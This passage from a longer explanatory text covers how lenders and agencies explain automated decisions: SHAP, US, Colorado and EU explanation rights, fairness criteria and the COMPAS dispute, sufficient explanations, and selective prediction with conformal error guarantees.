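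Fixing the problem given as a reason also does not guarantee approval. If Ms Keller improved her credit use until it matched that of the average applicant just above the pass mark, her score would rise by 14 points to 59, and the lender would still refuse her.

### Shapley values for complex models

A machine learning model does not usually have separate points for each factor. The effect of a high card balance may depend on income, the age of the account and many other inputs. Many developers therefore divide a prediction among its inputs using Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them into SHAP, now a widely used method.

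The calculation has three steps:

1. Start with the model's average output for a reference group, such as approved applicants.
2. Switch the inputs to the applicant's own values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs, and average the changes for each input.

In symbols, if there are *n* inputs and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in the set *S* have the applicant's values, the Shapley value of input *i* is

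φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The values always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference group's average.

For a scorecard, the order makes no difference, because each factor adds the same points whatever the others are. Ms Keller's Shapley values against approved applicants are therefore her shortfalls in the table: −25, −8 and −7. They add up to −40, the difference between her 45 points and the average of 85. Shapley values extend the scorecard method to complex models, but they also depend on a benchmark, as that method does.

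Complex models add a further difficulty when inputs overlap. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 5% chance of default. A missed payment raises this by 10 percentage points, and so does a debt in collection, but having both raises it by only 10 because they carry the same information. A short credit history adds 6 points in every case. An applicant with all three has a 21% chance of default. The table shows how many points three methods assign to each input.

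| Method | Missed payment | Debt in collection | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each input to a typical applicant | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Remove each input from this applicant | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Shapley values rank short history first, although the two payment problems together account for 10 of the 16 extra points. If the developer grouped them as "payment record", that factor would come first. The order does little harm here, because a notice can list all three. But if ten overlapping inputs shared the 10 points, each would get only 1, and four unrelated inputs worth 2 points each could fill the notice. The applicant would then not learn that the payment record mattered most.

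Developers must also decide what to do with the inputs they have not yet switched. One version draws them from the reference group without regard to the applicant's other values, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. Another version draws only realistic combinations, but it can assign importance to an input that the model never uses because that input is correlated with one the model does use. Regulation B allows a lender to name only factors that it scored, so the second version could produce an unlawful reason.

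### How far explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six popular explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, to models trained on several datasets, one of which contained German credit records. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how to rank them, and even whether an input had raised or lowered the prediction. Of 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their work. They had no agreed way to resolve them, and many relied on personal preference.

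These results do not give an error rate for denial notices. Some of the six methods suit neural networks better than the tree-based models that lenders often use, and the interviews covered few people. Methods may also give different results because they measure different things, as the three rows in the last table do, and such differences are not errors.

A more encouraging study of consumer lending, by the nonprofit research group FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified inputs that drove denials, even for complex models, but no tool did best on every test. A lender cannot assume that a tool works because it is popular. The lender has to choose a benchmark, a way of grouping inputs and a method, and record those choices so that a regulator can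 see how the lender arrived at its reasons.

It might also use a different kind of explanation, such as a sufficient explanation, which is a smallest set of inputs that fixes the model's output whatever values the other inputs take.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 federal rule

The CFPB applied the notice duty to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In 2023, it said that lenders may not just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped or what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

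CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The duty they interpreted remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which contains an exception for models that are hard to explain. The warning about sample forms also remains in the official commentary. CustomsMobile's copy of the Federal Reserve's parallel regulation states that checking the closest listed factor is not enough if the lender actually used another. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

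The withdrawal matters most for unusual data. A lender that relies on shopping habits can now argue more easily that "purchasing history" is specific enough, since "length of residence" is acceptable under the commentary. Applicants can still dispute that in court, but they can no longer cite current bureau guidance to support them.

In April 2026 the CFPB made larger changes to Regulation B, which took effect on July 21. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes disparate impact, the principle that a policy that is neutral on its face can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The rule amends four sections and parts of the commentary but leaves the notice duty in § 1002.9 unchanged. *CFPB Guts Core Equal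 Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, lists adverse action notices among the parts that "remain untouched".

The bureau argues that ECOA's text does not mention the effects of a lender's practices, and that earlier regulators relied on congressional reports instead. NCLC replies that the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, words that the Supreme Court had already read to cover effects in employment law. It adds that regulators of both parties accepted this reading for about 50 years.

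On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Fair Housing Alliance had already sued over them in the District of Columbia.

The notice has not changed, but applicants may be able to do less with it. Suppose a model counts the age of an applicant's car, and the lender therefore refuses a much larger share of one ethnic group. The lender must still give "age of automobile" as a reason in the notice. Under the old commentary, a lender that used such a factor could have been liable unless the factor met a legitimate business need that a less harmful method could not meet as well. The amended regulation prohibits the factor only if the lender chose or applied it to treat groups differently. NCLC notes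 that applicants can still challenge discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, and under some state laws for other loans. Courts could also reject the bureau's reading of ECOA.

### Colorado's law and rules

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one that adds duties of its own. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes the new act, which applies from January 1, 2027 to software that materially influences decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, public benefits and some other matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act, but the state has kept to the January date.

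Under Colorado's amended AI law, a lender has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant can request the personal data that the software used, have factual errors corrected, and ask for meaningful human review. In *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, Crosman (2026) describes this as showing customers all the data that AI used to turn them down. The law exempts certain organizations to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations, so its effect will vary between lenders.

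The right to correction covers false facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If the software recorded a loan that Ms Keller never took out, she could have it removed. But if it had all her facts right and still greatly overestimated her chance of default, she would have nothing to correct and would need the human review.

The state's lawyers wrote several drafts of the detailed rules. The August version, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required specific principal reasons and gave "credit score and length of employment" as an acceptable example. It also required companies to disclose any risk score that was a principal reason, along with the personal data behind it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and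 Employment Decisions* pointed out that a company would break the proposed rules if it could not give the principal reasons for the software's result. The CFPB took a similar position in its 2022 circular but has since withdrawn it. The state has revised the draft since August, so these details may differ in the final text.

Colorado's final rules, adopted on November 19, also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). According to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), the rules create a presumption that a software-generated score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the company looked at it before or while deciding. The company can rebut this with evidence about the reviewer, such as what else they considered, how much time they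 had and whether they had authority to disagree. Staney writes about hiring, but a lender could face the same presumption. It would make it harder for a company to argue, as the Canadian government did in the Chinook cases, that its software only displayed information.

Enforcement may be light at first. People cannot sue under the act itself, and until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. The attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the promise was not binding and did not define those terms, so businesses had nothing concrete to plan around.

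### The European right to an explanation

In European law, the duty to give reasons arises from the use of personal data rather than the denial of credit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee approve the score.

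In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, the court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

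For Ms Keller, this could mean learning that she would have passed with 35 points for credit use and everything else the same. That is more helpful than the words "credit use", but she would also have passed with 45 points for history, so the company still has to choose which change to describe, just as a US lender has to choose a benchmark.

The court also limited trade secrecy. A company that claims its information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. This is similar to letting an opposing expert examine a program under a court order, but the customer does not have to sue over the refused contract.

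Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a significant decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

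*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, one with a general start date of August 2, 2026, so an applicant could argue that the right already exists. But Article 86 depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are among those postponed, so it is safer to expect the right to work in practice from December 2027.

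The table compares what Ms Keller could learn under each law, assuming that it applied to her case.

| Law | What she could learn |
|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal reasons, such as "credit use" |
| FCRA | Who supplied her credit report, her credit score and the key factors that lowered it |
| Colorado's act | The software's role, the personal data it used, and how to correct errors or get a human review |
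| GDPR | How the system used her data, possibly including what would have changed the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### What a true reason proves

None of these laws requires the lender to show Ms Keller that refusing her was a good decision. Their most obvious benefit is helping her find mistakes in her file. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 26% of about 1,000 consumers found at least one possible error in their credit reports that could affect their scores. About 5% had errors serious enough that correcting them could have made a loan cheaper. If Ms Keller's notice lists "credit use" and she has hardly borrowed anything, she knows which part of her file to check.

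She can also contest the decision even when the facts are right. For example, she may have put a large work expense on her card that her employer has since reimbursed. A reviewer who learns this has case evidence that the model lacked. Without a reason for the denial, she would not know to mention it.

But a true statement of why the model refused her does not show that the refusal was warranted. Suppose the lender earns $400 on a customer who repays and loses $4,000 on one who defaults. Under the cost formula from the discussion of legal standards, refusing an applicant saves money only if the probability of default is above about 9%. If 16% of applicants with her score would default, the lender loses $304 on average by accepting one, and the refusal is reasonable. If only 6% would default, the lender gains $136 on average, and the refusal is a mistake even by its own standards. In both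 cases, the notice would truthfully give "credit use" as the reason. Brandes draws this distinction between the fidelity of a record and the merits of a decision.

The lender may not know which case it is in, because it does not lend to people with 45 points and so never sees whether they would have repaid. Judges have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail. The lender can estimate the answer from approved customers or from how rejected applicants handled other loans, but people who got credit elsewhere may differ from those who did not. It can test the pass mark more directly by lending to a small random sample of applicants below it and recording how many default, but this loses money if the pass mark is right.

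Regulation B requires limited evidence about the scoring system. Under the commentary in the CFPB's 2026 rule, a lender that uses age as a predictive factor must revalidate its system with its own data often enough to keep it statistically sound. A lender whose scorecard ignores age can send a lawful notice without meeting this requirement. Bank supervisors may ask for test results under other rules, but Ms Keller's letter will not include them.

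Having to give reasons could plausibly improve lending decisions, even if no single reason proves anything. A lender that must write "age of automobile" on thousands of notices may question whether the factor belongs in its model, and complaints from puzzled customers may push it to find out. Regulators can also look for patterns across many notices, and deterring discrimination was one of the original aims of requiring them. But notices improve decisions only if the stated reasons are the real ones, which an outsider cannot tell from the letter, and if somebody checks whether the factors predict default.

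## Three meanings of sufficiency in machine learning

Statisticians and machine learning researchers use "sufficient" for three precisely defined properties. A statistic can be sufficient for estimating an unknown quantity, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. A score can be sufficient for predicting an outcome, so that also knowing a person's group would not improve the prediction. A set of inputs can be sufficient to produce a model's output, so citing that set is one way to answer an applicant who asks why a lender refused her. Courts and scientists instead ask whether evidence is sufficient to support a claim about the world, such as that Mrs Hale's partner lives with her.

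### Sufficient statistics

*On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) describes the purpose of statistics as replacing a mass of data with a few numbers that keep the relevant information. A statistic is any number calculated from a sample. Fisher called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the quantity being estimated.

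Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and gets seven heads. Let θ be the coin's unknown chance of landing heads.

1. If the flips are independent, any particular sequence with seven heads and three tails has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, whatever the order.
2. There are 120 such sequences, so the probability of seven heads in any order is 120 × θ⁷(1 − θ)³.
3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 1/120. This is the probability of a particular sequence once we know that there were seven heads.
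4. That number does not contain θ, so the order of the flips carries no further information about the coin.

The number of heads is therefore a sufficient statistic for θ. The factorization theorem gives a quicker test. A statistic *T* is sufficient for θ exactly when the probability of the data *x* splits into two factors:

P(*x*; θ) = *g*(*T*(*x*), θ) × *h*(*x*)

The factor *g* depends on the data only through *T*, and *h* does not depend on θ. For *n* coin flips with *T* heads, *g* is θ^*T* × (1 − θ)^(*n* − *T*) and *h* is 1. Penn State's *Lesson 24* gives the same proof for a survey in which 22 of 40 people like Pepsi.

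A statistic that is not sufficient wastes data. Fisher compared two ways of estimating the spread of measurements that follow a bell curve. One uses the squares of their deviations from the average, and the other uses the sizes of the deviations, ignoring sign. The second method needs about 14% more observations to be equally precise.

But a sufficient statistic can come from far too little data. Seven heads in ten flips give a much less certain estimate than 700 in 1,000, yet the number of heads is a sufficient statistic in both cases. It would be sufficient even after a single flip. Sufficiency in this sense means that the summary is as informative as the full data, even if the full data tell us very little.

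Sufficiency also depends on assumptions about where the data came from. If somebody swapped the coin halfway through, the order of the flips would matter. Fisher thought that every practical statistician should often ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" For HMRC's travel flag, the total number of correct flags would have been a sufficient summary if the flag had been equally reliable everywhere. But it was much less reliable in Northern Ireland, and the total alone would not show that difference.

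### Group sufficiency

A score has group sufficiency if a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group. Once we know the score, group membership adds nothing, just as the order of the flips adds nothing once we know the number of heads. If *Y* is 1 when the outcome occurs, *R* is the score and *A* is the person's group, then

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *b*)

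for every score *r* and every pair of groups *a* and *b*.

This requirement is slightly weaker than calibration within each group. A badly calibrated score like Mrs Hale's 0.91 can still satisfy group sufficiency if the same share of claims with that score is fraudulent in every group.

A score can also pass this test with almost no evidence behind it. If 16% of men and 16% of women default on their loans, a lender could give every applicant a score of 16% without reading any applications, and the score would mean the same thing for both sexes.

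Developers often get approximate group sufficiency without trying. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under certain conditions, ordinary training brings a model close to calibration in each group. This can happen even if the model isn't given group membership, though the other inputs must then generally reveal it indirectly. The resulting model strongly violates another common fairness criterion, which requires equal error rates across groups.

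### Why equal error rates conflict with group sufficiency

Suppose a tool labels people "high risk" or "low risk". Group sufficiency requires that people with the same label have the same chance of the outcome in every group. For the high-risk label, this chance is the positive predictive value (PPV). Equal error rates instead require every group to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). The FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool labels high risk, and the FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom it labels low risk.

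Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these quantities with the base rate *p*. It takes three steps to derive:

1. Correct high-risk labels make up a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrong ones make up (1 − *p*) × FPR.
2. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong labels for every correct one. Therefore (1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
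3. Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same. The first factor differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are a tool that produces no false positives and a tool that detects no actual positives.

The table applies the equation to two groups of 3,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each.

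| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 1,500 | 600 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 1,050 | 420 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 700 | 280 |
| People without the outcome | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

A developer could equalize the error rates instead. If both groups had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, high-risk labels would be correct 78% of the time in the group with the higher base rate, but only 47% of the time in the other.

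The conflict is easier to understand through the likelihood ratio, which is (1 − FNR) / FPR for a high-risk label. If the error rates are equal, the label is equally strong evidence in both groups. But when the groups have different base rates, the label must be stronger evidence in one group than in the other to give both the same final probability, which is what equal PPVs require. In the table, its likelihood ratio is 1.5 for the first group and 6 for the second.

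Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* examines approximate versions of the two criteria. A developer who accepts small differences in both may be able to avoid a large difference in either, especially if the base rates are close.

### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict was behind a well-known argument about COMPAS, the risk score used in the *Loomis* case. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analysed data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The first two rows of the table give its results, as reported in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The base rates come from Chouldechova's analysis of the same data, and the last two rows can be calculated from the others.

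| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but labelled high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but labelled low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| High-risk labels that were correct | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio of a high-risk label | 1.6 | 2.2 |

These figures cover any new offence within two years, so they are higher than the earlier figures for violent offences.

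Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that similar shares of Black and white defendants with high-risk labels went on to reoffend. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS roughly met this standard at any cut-off of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. The argument for Northpointe's standard is that a judge should be able to read a label the same way for everyone. If the label meant a much higher risk for one race, a judge would have to consider the defendant's race to interpret it.

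ProPublica's supporters can answer that this does not help a defendant who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova shows how the difference in false positive rates could affect such people. If a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not (12 × 0.214). Some critics objected that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large gap in false positive rates remained at 7.

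Both sides described the data correctly. The difference in base rates made some gap unavoidable but did not determine its size. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, base rates of 51% and 39% would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found it was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

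Neither side emphasized that, judging by the likelihood ratios, a high-risk label was weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one. The two ended up with similar probabilities because the Black defendant started from a higher group base rate. Anyone who wants courts to rely on individualized evidence has reason to object, even if the final probabilities are accurate.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This inflated the share of high-risk labels that appeared correct. It barely changed the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among people who did, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

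A more basic problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. Suppose police arrest 90% of the people who reoffend in one group and 60% in another, and never arrest anyone who has not reoffended. If 54% of people with a certain score are rearrested in each group, the score has group sufficiency for rearrest. But 60% of the first group and 90% of the second with that score reoffended, so it does not have group sufficiency for reoffending.

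In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) challenge the view that fairer models endanger the public by making worse predictions. They argue that a fairness constraint can correct distortions in arrest data, so a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crime no worse. They also report that race is a cause of higher COMPAS scores and that such models worsen the bias already in the data. Their distinction between predicting arrests and predicting crime is a strong point, but it also limits their conclusion. They acknowledge that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, so nobody can directly check whether the constrained model predicts crime better.

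### Sufficient explanations on a small loan rule

A sufficient explanation is a set of input values that guarantees a single output, whatever values the other inputs take. No input can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. Researchers also call this an abductive explanation.

Suppose Ms Keller asks another lender for a loan. This lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both an income of at least $40,000 and no missed payments. It refuses everyone else. Ms Keller earns $30,000, has missed a payment and has no guarantor, so the lender refuses her.

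| Facts held fixed | Could the other facts still lead to approval? |
|---|---|
| Low income | Yes, with a guarantor |
| No guarantor | Yes, with a higher income and no missed payment |
| Low income and missed payment | Yes, with a guarantor |
| Low income and no guarantor | No |
| Missed payment and no guarantor | No |

The last two rows are both sufficient explanations of the same size, but sufficient explanations can differ in size. If the lender also refused everyone in bankruptcy, "bankruptcy" alone would be a sufficient explanation for a bankrupt applicant with Ms Keller's record, and the two-item explanations would still be sufficient. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which studies linear models that can decline to answer, calls the shortest sufficient explanation a "minimum-size" explanation.

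Knowing why the lender refused Ms Keller is different from knowing what change would reverse the decision. The smallest such change is finding a guarantor. Without one, she would need both a higher income and a clean payment record. Any successful change must alter at least one fact in every sufficient explanation, because an explanation left intact would still guarantee a refusal.

This matters when a file contains a mistake. If Ms Keller proves that she never missed a payment, the lender will still refuse her, because her low income and lack of a guarantor are enough for a refusal. A reviewer therefore needs to see all the sufficient explanations, while an applicant planning her next step may need to know only what change would reverse the decision. US lenders must give their principal reasons for a denial, but those reasons do not have to form a sufficient explanation.

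### What exact explanations cost

Logic-based methods find a sufficient explanation by elimination:

1. Fix every input at the applicant's own value.
2. Free one input, and check whether any values of the freed inputs would change the output.
3. If none would, leave that input free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat for each remaining input.

The order in which the program frees inputs can change the answer. If it starts with Ms Keller's income, it will find "missed payment and no guarantor". If it starts with the missed payment, it will find "low income and no guarantor". The program also cannot test each input separately and then discard all those that seem irrelevant. Freeing either her income or her missed payment alone would not affect the refusal, but freeing both would allow a high income with a clean record, which would lead to approval.

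The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and each check can be slow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that a single check is NP-complete for neural networks, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Finding a minimum-size explanation is generally harder still, because the program has to compare all possible explanations.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by calculating limits on how much a batch of inputs could change the output. If the combined effect is too small to matter, the program frees the whole batch at once. It then passes what remains to VERIX+, an existing exact method. The researchers tested this on small networks that recognize handwritten digits and traffic signs. The table shows the average number of pixels in an explanation and the time needed to find it.

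| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 seconds | 224 pixels, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 seconds | 114 pixels, 34 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 138 seconds |

FAME's explanations were slightly larger for one of the traffic-sign networks, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The running times are practical for checking a few decisions on an ordinary computer, but the size of the explanations is a bigger obstacle. A digit image has 784 pixels, and these explanations include between 15% and 36% of them. People can look at pixels highlighted on an image, but a letter listing 114 reasons for refusing a loan would not help the applicant.

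The guarantee is also narrower than the definition used for Ms Keller's loan. It covers only small changes to the other pixels, of at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Pixel values usually range from 0 to 1. If the other pixels could take any value, the smallest sufficient explanation would be at least as large and possibly much larger.

Exact explanations are more promising for credit models than for image models because credit models often have far fewer inputs. They are quick to find for some simple models, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that they become hard to compute for neural networks and for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

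### Anchors and selected passages

Accepting explanations that almost always hold takes less computation. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program that searches for a short rule under which the model's output stays the same in at least 95% of the cases where the rule applies. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it generates random cases that satisfy each candidate rule, runs the model on them, and keeps the rule under which the output changes least often. Among rules that reach 95%, it gives priority to those that apply to more cases. The program only needs to run the model, so it works without access to the model's code.

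One anchor for a model that predicted whether Lending Club loans would go bad was a FICO credit score of 649 or less, which is short enough to state in a denial letter. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people who saw other explanations or none.

The missing 5% can contain what an applicant most needs to know. Suppose only 3% of low-income applicants to Ms Keller's lender have a guarantor. The lender then refuses 97% of low-income applicants, so "low income" qualifies as an anchor by itself. She would not learn from this anchor that a guarantor would get her the loan.

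Anchors can also reveal flaws in a model. For a model that predicted rearrest after prison, one anchor included being male and Black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair for bail decisions. In another test, a system was given a picture of a dog and asked what animal it featured. The system correctly answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?" The anchor accurately explained the original answer, even though the word "What" is no evidence that a picture contains a dog.

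For text, researchers can test whether a selected passage is enough to reproduce a model's output. They run the model on the full text and then on the passage alone:

loss of confidence = P(output | full text) − P(output | passage alone)

A loss near zero means the passage is nearly sufficient for the output. Suppose a model assigns "undeclared partner" a probability of 0.91 from a caseworker's full notes on Mrs Hale, and 0.88 from only the words "a man's coat was hanging in the hall". The loss is 0.03. The passage explains the model's output well, but it does not show that Mrs Hale has a partner, because the coat could belong to her brother. The loss also does not measure whether the full notes contain enough to answer the question.

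*ERASER* (2019) combines seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that supported the correct answer. Researchers can use it to measure whether a model's selected passages match the human ones and whether the model relied on them. These can differ because a model might choose the same passage as a person but base its answer on something else. The second measurement is imperfect, since a model shown a single sentence may change its confidence only because the input is unlike its training data. *ERASER* describes measuring faithfulness to the model as a problem that needs more research.

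### Passing all three tests without enough evidence

The electricity rule from Mrs Hale's imagined letter could pass all three tests. Suppose the agency flags every claimant whose surname appears on two electricity accounts in the same street. Suppose it then investigates a random sample of 1,000 flagged claims and finds fraud in 30.

If the agency models each flagged claim as having the same unknown chance of fraud, the number 30 is a sufficient statistic for the flag's accuracy. If the fraud rate is 3% among both flagged men and flagged women, and the rates for unflagged men and women also match, the flag has group sufficiency with respect to sex. The shared surname is a complete sufficient explanation of every flag, because nothing else in the file can change the output.

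Yet a flagged claimant has only a 3% chance of having committed fraud, compared with 2% for claimants in general. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so the flag is very weak evidence of fraud. The 30 confirmed cases are useful because they show how weak the flag is, but the agency still knows almost nothing about Mrs Hale's household.

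## Models that decline to answer when evidence is missing

A flag that is right 3% of the time should not decide a claim by itself, so a system that uses weak evidence needs a way to leave cases open. A system abstains when it declines to decide, or passes the case to a person, because the evidence is insufficient. Engineers call a system that can abstain a selective predictor.

### Error and coverage

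A selective predictor scores how well the evidence supports an answer, and answers only if the score reaches a cut-off τ. Two quantities describe how it performs:

coverage = P(score ≥ τ)

error rate = P(answer is wrong | score ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and the error rate counts mistakes only among those cases. Raising the cut-off for answering usually lowers both, so a system can achieve a low error rate by answering too few cases to be useful.

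Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, measured the trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more often for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that interprets images. They tested it on 1,440 claims that a certain object appears in a photograph, half of them true. They scored each claim by how much more likely the model rated it with the photograph than with a black image. The model could assert only 18% of the claims if errors were to stay at or below 5%, and only 40% if 20% errors were allowed.

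Half of the claims were false, so even a perfect filter could have asserted only about 53% of them with 5% errors. The researchers' description of this as refusing four out of five questions therefore makes the result sound worse than it is, but the model still failed to assert about two-thirds of the true claims. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an old model, but three newer ones did no better on a standard benchmark, where they asserted at most 9% of the claims with a target of 10% errors.

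### Conformal guarantees

The 18% figure comes from the same claims that the researchers used to find the cut-off, so the error rate on new claims could be higher. Conformal methods choose the cut-off using a calibration set, a sample of cases with known answers, and guarantee a limit on the error rate for new cases. The version that Xu and colleagues use would work as follows for an agency that wants at most 5% errors:

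1. The agency lists some possible cut-offs before looking at the calibration cases.
2. For each cut-off, it counts how many calibration cases the system would decide and how many of those it would get wrong.
3. From these counts, it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. It uses the lowest cut-off with an upper limit of 5% or less. If there is none, the system abstains on everything.

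Suppose the agency accepts a 10% risk of choosing a cut-off whose true error rate is above 5%. If it considers only one cut-off, 45 decided cases without a mistake are enough. If it considers 20, one of them could pass by luck, so the method divides the 10% risk among them, and each then needs 104 cases without a mistake. This caution reduces coverage. With a guaranteed error limit of 5%, LLaVA-1.5-7B could assert only 14% of claims.

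The guarantee can hold for any model, even one with badly calibrated scores. It requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be interchangeable, as if drawn at random from the same pool, and the system to score them in the same way. A guarantee based on HMRC's pilot would not have covered the rollout, which followed a different procedure. The answers in the calibration set must also be correct, and Michigan's unreviewed fraud findings were often wrong.

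The limit also applies only to the average error rate over all decided cases. If the error rate is 3% for 90% of those cases and 23% for the other 10%, the average is still 5%. Someone in the smaller group might reasonably feel that the guarantee does not protect them.

Collecting more evidence can invalidate the guarantee. Xu and colleagues used the model to rescore claims against enlarged parts of the photograph and kept the highest score. This raised the scores of many true claims, but also of some false ones. With the original cut-off, set for a 5% error rate, coverage rose to 47%, but the error rate exceeded 5% in all 300 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases.

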